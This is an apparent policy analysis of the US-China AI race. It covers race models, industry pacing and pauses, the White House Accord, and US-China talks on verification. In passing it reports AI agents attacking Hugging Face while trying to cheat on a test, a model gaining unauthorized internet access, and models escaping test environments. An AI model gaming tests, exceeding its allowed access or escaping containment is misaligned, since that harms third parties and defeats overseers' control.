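*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the bleakest conclusion. In its model, two states are close to deploying AGI, and deployment costs I. With probability π, the AGI works safely and is worth V, and the state that deploys second gets a share S of that value. Otherwise, a disaster causes each state a loss of D.

value of going first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

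value of going second = SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), no matter how large D is.

With I = 1, π = 0.5, S = 0 and D = 10, a state prefers to go first once AGI is worth more than 2, but deploying it has a positive expected value only above 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 5, going first has an expected value of −3.5 and going second −5, so both states race towards an outcome that each expects to be bad. If the disaster were ten times worse (D = 100), the region would run from 2 to 102.

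Distrust gives a state a second reason to go first. If it believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, it thinks that going first protects the world from a more careless rival. With D at 10, the state would then deploy AGI of any positive value. A state that feared disaster more would be even more eager to go first.

The weak point in Tan's comparison is that it omits the option of neither state deploying, which gives both 0, better than −3.5. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy anyway. In Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence, a side that waits survives, so the disaster term no longer cancels out. With the numbers above, a state would then act only if the prize exceeded 12. The conclusion therefore depends on Tan's worst-case assumption about what happens to a state that waits.

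Sharing AGI's value would remove the suicide region even under Tan's assumptions. In the example, the state that came second would need to receive about 45 per cent of that value. Neither state would then gain by deploying first until deployment was worthwhile in its own right.

### The assumptions that matter most

| Assumption | Encourages racing | Encourages restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize | The winner takes everything | The loser keeps a large share |
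| Effect of holding back | The rival causes the same danger anyway | Disaster becomes less likely |
| What each side can see | Cheating stays hidden for a long time | Each side soon knows if the other speeds up |
| Cost of safety | Precautions cost a lot of speed | Precautions cost little speed |

In all of these models, a disaster harms every state, so that alone can't explain why they disagree. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses makes disaster less likely, because it might still win and would then win safely, while in Tan's model waiting doesn't protect anyone. Tan's assumption is most plausible in the last days before deployment, when a rival may already have decided what to do. It is less plausible years earlier, when each government can still influence the other.

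The models also make different assumptions about how safety affects speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. In Tan's model, developers gain safety only by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances on its own, and faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If developers could make their AI systems much safer without losing time, most of the pressure to neglect safety would disappear.

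### What can be measured for the United States and China

The American lead is the easiest quantity to measure. It has been between four and nine months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since early 2025. But no formula converts months into Armstrong and colleagues' Δ or Roussel and colleagues' capability gap, and the index mostly leaves out unreleased models.

Researchers can also partly measure how much each side can see of the other's work. Outsiders can examine the leading Chinese open-weight models more closely than the strongest American ones. Neither country can reliably see what the other's companies are developing internally. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, L is the time between finishing a model internally and releasing it. Companies know how long this is and could disclose it.

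Companies also know how much compute and staff time their safety work uses and how long it delays each release. A full set of these figures from both countries would replace one of the models' least certain inputs, the resources and time that safety requires.

The size of the prize is much harder to measure. Gan acknowledges that the values the two-country model assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence. Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" implies that the winner takes everything, but politicians have other reasons to talk that way, so governments' actions are better evidence. Both governments' handling of H200 chips suggests that neither expects the winner to take everything within a year or two.

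Estimates of the danger vary even more. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, while the AI Futures Project puts it at 75 per cent for a race at full speed. Even an agreed figure for the total risk would not be enough to apply the models, because they depend on how much the risk falls when one side slows down, and no survey or test has measured that.

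## Has rivalry with China made American developers move faster?

OpenAI's chief executive said that DeepSeek's R1 prompted the company to bring some releases forward. Kimi K3 probably helped push down American prices. There is little evidence that either model made American companies build more powerful systems sooner or weaken their safety rules. American developers mostly race one another, and OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some work in the months after K3. China has had a clearer effect on the debate about slowing down, in which supporters and opponents argue over how much of its lead the United States would lose.

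### What would count as evidence

An American company could respond to a Chinese advance by releasing a model early, spending more, testing for less time or relaxing a safety rule. Timing alone is weak evidence of such a response, because important models come out so often that almost any American release follows a Chinese one. Stronger evidence would be a company changing an existing plan soon after a Chinese release, when no American competitor had given it the same reason to change.

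Executives' explanations are useful but not neutral, because blaming China can help a company argue for lighter regulation and playing China down can reassure investors. Plans a company announced before a Chinese release are more reliable evidence.

American companies were racing each other before any Chinese company had a model comparable to ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

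### After DeepSeek-R1

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, American technology shares fell sharply. That day Sam Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. But Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in a couple of weeks, so it arrived on schedule. OpenAI may have brought other releases forward, but it did not publish its earlier timetable.

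R1 had a clearer effect on how open OpenAI was. In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January, Altman said that OpenAI would show users more of its models' reasoning and credited R1 for the change, which OpenAI made within a week. He also said that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source, and in August 2025 the company published the weights of two models.

OpenAI charged 63 per cent less per token for o3-mini than for its predecessor, o1-mini. But prices had been falling for years. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that people shocked by R1's low cost had missed an ongoing trend.

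Announcements about spending came thick and fast that winter:

| Company | Plan | Announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 fiscal year | 3 January |
| OpenAI and partners | $500 billion on the Stargate data centres over four years | 21 January |
| Meta | $60–65 billion of capital spending in 2025 | 24 January |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | about $75 billion of capital spending in 2025 | 4 February |
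| Amazon | about $100 billion of capital spending in 2025 | 6 February |

Microsoft announced its plan before R1 existed, and the $500 billion project was announced only a day after R1's release, so it must have been arranged earlier. Alphabet and Amazon gave their figures with their annual results, when they usually discuss spending. The companies went ahead even though investors were asking whether R1 had made such large sums unnecessary. R1 evidently did not reduce American spending, but the timing of these announcements gives no reason to think R1 increased it.

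### After Kimi K3

K3 drew a similar reaction in July 2026. The head of Arena, which ranks AI models, said K3 might be the biggest release of the year (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*). The analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one after R1, but thought K3 threatened OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

Prices moved within weeks. The table gives the figures in Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026), in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

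| Model | Before | After | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI's light model) | 1 / 6 | 0.20 / 1.20 | about three weeks before 21 August |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5 / 30 | 4 / 20 | 21 August, for three months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | about twice as much for the previous version | 0.75 / 3.75 | 13 August, until 1 January 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 2 / 10, with a 50 per cent rise planned | 2 / 10 | Anthropic cancelled the rise due on 1 September |

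Anthropic's decision to drop a planned price rise is the best evidence of a response to Chinese competition. Anthropic said it wanted to give business customers stable costs, while OpenAI attributed its price cuts to more efficient models. Huxiu reports a widespread view that the companies were responding both to cheap Chinese models and to one another. But Chinese companies were not simply undercutting their competitors, since Moonshot had raised its output price more than 3.5-fold with K3 and DeepSeek had warned of large increases. Google and Anthropic also had reason to cut their prices once OpenAI, an American competitor, had done so.

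Lower prices also do not mean faster development. Liu (2026) reports in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that K3 revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive approach, but that analysts still expected demand for compute to keep rising. An increase in American spending after July would therefore be hard to attribute to K3.

Frontier AI development seemed to slow. On 19 August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. No company had formally agreed to slow down, but the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry body to test them.

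### Testing time and safety rules

OpenAI was already shortening safety tests before R1 was released. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had compressed testing of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI unveiled the model the day before Google's annual developer conference.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days, rather than the months they once had. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The report came less than three months after the release of DeepSeek's R1, but the earlier case and the named competitors both suggest that the pressure came from other American companies.

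Some safety policies let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

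In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise not to train a model unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

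The two competitor clauses don't mention China or foreign developers, although they would cover both. R1 cannot have prompted Anthropic's clause, which came three months earlier. OpenAI's clause came three months after R1, but it also came after Anthropic's. A Chinese release could still trigger either clause, especially an open-weight model with safeguards as weak as K3's. If OpenAI relaxed its rules because of such a model, its policy would require it to announce the change.

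### OpenAI's two pauses

Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and rewrite its safety rules. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access.

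The August pause is the stronger evidence against the idea that rivalry with China makes American developers move faster. It began about a month after K3 came out, when Chinese models were unusually close to American ones and a company worried about China had most reason to hurry. The two pauses together lasted about 25 days. At the usual rate of progress, a complete halt of that length would have set OpenAI back about one point on Epoch AI's index, and K3 was five points behind the best American model. OpenAI could therefore pause for that long without losing its place to a Chinese developer, and Anthropic and Google were more likely to benefit.

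### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. He had argued earlier in the year that authoritarian countries would simply keep going if democratic ones slowed down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing course:

- Since about the summer, AI had been improving drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.
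- In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a test, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

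Altman promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

Critics quickly brought up China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, shared Trump's view that winning the race mattered most. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would not matter as much.

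Amodei had tried to answer the first objection in advance. He promised that pacing would preserve the American lead, and asked the government to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling. That part of the plan offended Beijing, whose commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the gap.

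American antitrust law was a more immediate obstacle. Competitors that agree to limit their output can break it, so Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

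### A speed limit on AI building AI

At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation. Anthropic also announced two voluntary steps, which Parekh describes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one; Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

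Six weeks is a significant delay, equal to about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index if all progress stopped during that time. But it came when the American lead was growing again and Anthropic had the top-ranked model, so it does not show that Anthropic would slow down under pressure. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so rivalry with China limits how far he is willing to slow down, even if it does not make him speed up.

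The AI Futures Project thinks this is not enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China insists on racing, the group thinks American companies should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI wants to pace development too.

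### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

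1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during training and use. It also checks for cyber, biological and chemical risks and makes sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
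4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer is a response to the companies' own accidents, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed models that got out of their test environments. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

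The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies may develop their models, so Gan expects it not to affect their speed. A company that passed every audit could double its training compute the next day without breaking its promise.

The signatories disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said it showed the companies accepting responsibility. OpenAI launched a new personal assistant and other products the same day. Its most capable models were still out of training, so it could slow frontier research and keep competing for customers.

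### How fast is the frontier moving?

METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of AI models, or the length of task they can complete, was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Its original study, published in March 2025, had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or a little more than threefold growth a year. Public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in the November report, compared with about an hour in March 2025, though the newer tests use different and harder tasks.

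The acceleration alone does not show that rivalry with China caused it. The earlier acceleration on Epoch AI's index began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, four months before R1. Amodei attributes the speed-up in 2026 mainly to AI systems' growing role in AI research, which would make development faster even if a company had no competitors. Companies have also bought far more compute. No one can test whether progress over those two years would have been slower without Chinese developers.

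### American rivals or a Chinese threat?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the race as a handful of technology companies competing for market share and investors' cash, and adds that Amodei's own company was winning. Events since 2022 mostly support this description. The code red at Google, the rushed tests of GPT-4o and the competitor clause in Anthropic's policy all came before R1. The strongest models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a company that slows down is most likely to lose customers to another American one.

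Chinese developers still add pressure, particularly on prices. In Gan's model, every additional competitor makes each company race harder, and this applies to China's Moonshot as much as to America's xAI. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". If they stop, he said, "less conscientious people take their place", though he did not say whether he meant Americans or Chinese.

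The other view is that China matters more politically than commercially. The US government could in principle make all American companies slow down together, which would remove much of their commercial reason to hurry, but it cannot make Chinese companies do the same. Opponents of regulation can therefore argue that any limit would help China. That argument helped delay Trump's 2026 order on frontier AI, but only by twelve days.

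Rivalry with China has not stopped all regulation. California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, and Anthropic rejected the claim that such state laws would give China the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety measures campaigners propose would change the race by only 1 or 2 per cent. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, a loss of 2 per cent would leave it with 9.8 times as much.

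How much China constrains American policy depends mainly on how long a slowdown would last. Audits and published safety plans take little time, and pauses of a few weeks fit easily within an American lead of four to nine months. Amodei's extra year or two would not fit unless Chinese developers also slowed down or had much less access to American chips and models. The many years that Lifland wants would require an agreement with China.

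## Can the two countries limit the race?

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A limit on development would require each government to check what the other was building. Inspectors could count chips and large data centres, but they could easily miss better algorithms, distillation and unreleased models.

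Strategists also disagree about whether to seek a limit. Some want the United States to keep a long enough lead that it can use some of that time to work on safety. Others would rely on the threat of sabotage to deter either country from trying to dominate the other.

### Keeping a lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. As American AI approached superintelligence, the United States could use part of its lead for alignment research, then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country that is six months ahead can pause for up to six months without falling behind its rival.

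Rendall and colleagues think this plan assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or disarm it without suffering unacceptable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign of that in an administration that seeks "global AI dominance". An American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

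A country cannot keep its lead and also use it up by slowing down. A government that treats every month of its lead as vital to national security will find it hard to give up six months, and the recent American lead has been only four to nine months.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

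1. Each country watches the other's most advanced AI projects.
2. If one project seems likely to give its owner dominance, the rival threatens to disable it. It could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to attacks on power supplies or data centres.
3. Each country expects this response, so neither makes a bid for dominance.

Deterrence of this kind requires neither trust nor a treaty. "Superintelligence Strategy" also warns that in an unrestrained race, rival powers might each accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, which it compares to "global Russian roulette".

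The main objection is that the threat may not be believable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. However, they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

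Another weakness is that no one can say when a training run becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but one that acts too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

### The case for agreeing on limits

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers.

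At most one country can win, so the first danger is that the United States might lose, particularly if American talk of a race spurs China to compete harder.

The second is war. Military AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis. A country that was losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both governments might expect to win the same war. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage could attack before that happened. The race would also raise the stakes over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

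Rendall and colleagues do not think a preventive war is likely at present. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

The third danger, which they consider potentially the worst, is losing control of AI. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so a race would favour those who take fewer precautions. It would also leave less time for alignment research, divert people and money from it, and make both governments more secretive. The least cautious developer could then decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though this measures expert worry rather than the risk itself.

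Two of these dangers count against racing only under certain conditions. Supporters of a race also fear being overtaken, so the first danger is an argument for restraint only if American racing makes China go faster. The third depends on alignment being difficult. If alignment turns out to be easy, the case for restraint rests mostly on the risk of war.

The obvious objection to restraint is that if the United States slowed down and China secretly carried on, China could overtake it and the world would still be exposed to a Chinese accident. American officials reason similarly. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November his treasury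 secretary, Scott Bessent, called the lead of American developers the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Rendall and colleagues accept that much depends on whether governments could verify an agreement and would tolerate the monitoring. They are therefore more hopeful about sharing safety research, which requires no inspectors. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent AI, so each has a reason to share ways of keeping control. Sharing AI safety techniques is harder than sharing a lock, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

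### What the governments have agreed

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas the United States wanted to manage specific risks.

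That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president, largely because of how it was staffed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI in September during trade consultations, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Before those talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected little more than agreement on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

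Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. The lists match closely on AI but use different names for it. According to CBS, the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", or SI, for the technology. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

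The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Neither government appears to have published a text specifying the guardrails.

The official Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The report mentions neither guardrails nor military AI.

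The military pledge comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version is narrower, so an air-defence system that fires within seconds could break the first but not the second. A person who approves a machine's targets without time to examine them is also "involved". Neither side has explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

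| Subject | American side | Chinese side | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Biden affirmed it in November 2024 | Xi affirmed it at the same meeting | A statement by two presidents |
| Regular talks | "SI Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026" | On both written lists |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | On both written lists |
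| Military crisis communication | Agreed to speed up work | Wants a memorandum "as soon as possible" | Still to be concluded in late September |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent described an agreement | Xi spoke only of human control in general | No published text |

None of these is a treaty, and nothing made public provides for inspections or penalties. The November talks were meant to cover how each side tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They involved no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account nor Reuters' report of his later remarks mentions a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the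 G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel could be the most useful of these agreements. If a runaway American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Both sides worry about accidents. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

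### What inspectors could count

Suppose the two governments agreed to cap the size of training runs. They could check the cap in four steps:

1. Each government declares its advanced chips and the data centres that hold them.
2. Its rival compares the declaration with factory output and sales records. This is feasible because few factories can make such chips.
3. Both look for undeclared data centres, using satellite images and electricity records.
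4. Inspectors visit the declared sites to find out what the chips are doing, since the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions.

Electricity use would reveal the largest projects. An H200 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. A 100-day training run the size of Grok 4's would need 146,000 of these chips and draw about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. A run the size of Qwen3-Max's would need 4,400 chips and draw only about 6 megawatts, less than many ordinary data centres.

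Inspecting how chips are used is harder. An operator could log each training run, save regular snapshots of the model, and let inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of the run to see whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the pieces were false, checking 50 would have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^50) of exposing at least one. This method works well at declared sites but cannot detect training at hidden ones.

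The initial declaration is another weak point. The Center for a New American Security's central estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If most of them were as powerful as an H200, the 140,000 chips would almost be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

### What inspectors would miss

Satellites cannot detect better algorithms. If new methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 146,000 chips today would take about 5,400 in three years. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models every year. Rendall and colleagues expect such improvements eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which would defeat any agreement based on counting chips.

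Distillation is just as hard to detect, because it can take only hours on a hundred chips. Finished models are also easy to hide. At four bits per parameter, a model as large as Kimi K3 takes 1.4 terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard disk. An agreement could restrict large new training runs much more reliably than it could restrict copying or the use of existing models.

### What inspection would give away

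A full list of data centres would also identify targets for the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. Inspectors who examined training logs could learn a company's methods and the composition of its data, and anyone with access to the snapshots could copy the model. American companies that accuse Chinese developers of stealing their models' abilities would be unlikely to invite Chinese officials to inspect those models. China would have to reveal how many restricted chips it had obtained and how well its own chips worked.

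Inspectors could check a training run without seeing everything if the two countries jointly built a sealed computer that repeats part of the run and reports only whether it matches the log. Both would have to trust that the machine had no hidden way to leak data. That is a difficult engineering problem, but a much smaller obstacle than opening every company's files.

### How one missile treaty worked

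The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, inspected each other's bases, and stationed inspectors outside one missile plant in each country.

The treaty was workable partly because it banned the missiles completely, so a single one found after the deadline would prove a violation. It also limited what inspectors could learn. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors measured and X-rayed the containers that left the plant but had no right to study the missile's design. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, thought inspectors had to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, but did not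 have to catch every violation.

Like missile plants, chip factories and very large data centres are few, conspicuous and slow to build. Nitze's standard suits them too, since inspectors could ignore small experiments and look for projects large enough to change the balance. But AI chips have millions of legitimate uses, so governments could only limit them, not ban them outright, and a limit is harder to verify than a ban.

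The treaty's regular inspections stopped in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement would probably need inspections for as long as it lasted, and rules that changed with the technology.

### How chips and distillation complicate the talks

Both disputes are already part of the diplomacy. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that AI risks and intellectual property would top the agenda for the September summit, and that Chinese commentators expected tighter American controls regardless of the outcome. Brookings lists chip export controls and China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue has to settle.

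So far the disputes have not stopped the talks. The leaders agreed on the incident channel less than three weeks after American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and they met in Shenzhen three days after the United States announced new limits on rented chips. Bessent said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip limits would test the détente.

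A limit on compute would be hard to negotiate separately from export controls. Freezing both countries at their current levels would lock in the American advantage that those controls are meant to protect, so China would have little reason to accept. An equal ceiling would require the United States to give up that advantage. China could ask for looser chip controls in return for accepting inspections, but the extra chips would help it catch up if the agreement collapsed.

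An honest Chinese declaration would include chips smuggled in violation of American law, and could expose the people who supplied them. The United States might therefore have to promise not to use the declaration in prosecutions.

If China depends on distilling American models, an American pause would be less risky. But officials who believe China depends on them also have reason to restrict access to the models, and so to share less about how they work. The two sides discussed distillation in Chengdu in July, but China made no concrete commitments.

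George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade is easier to make progress on than AI or chip controls and could help the two governments build trust. The governments still have to settle tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce, possibly in Miami.
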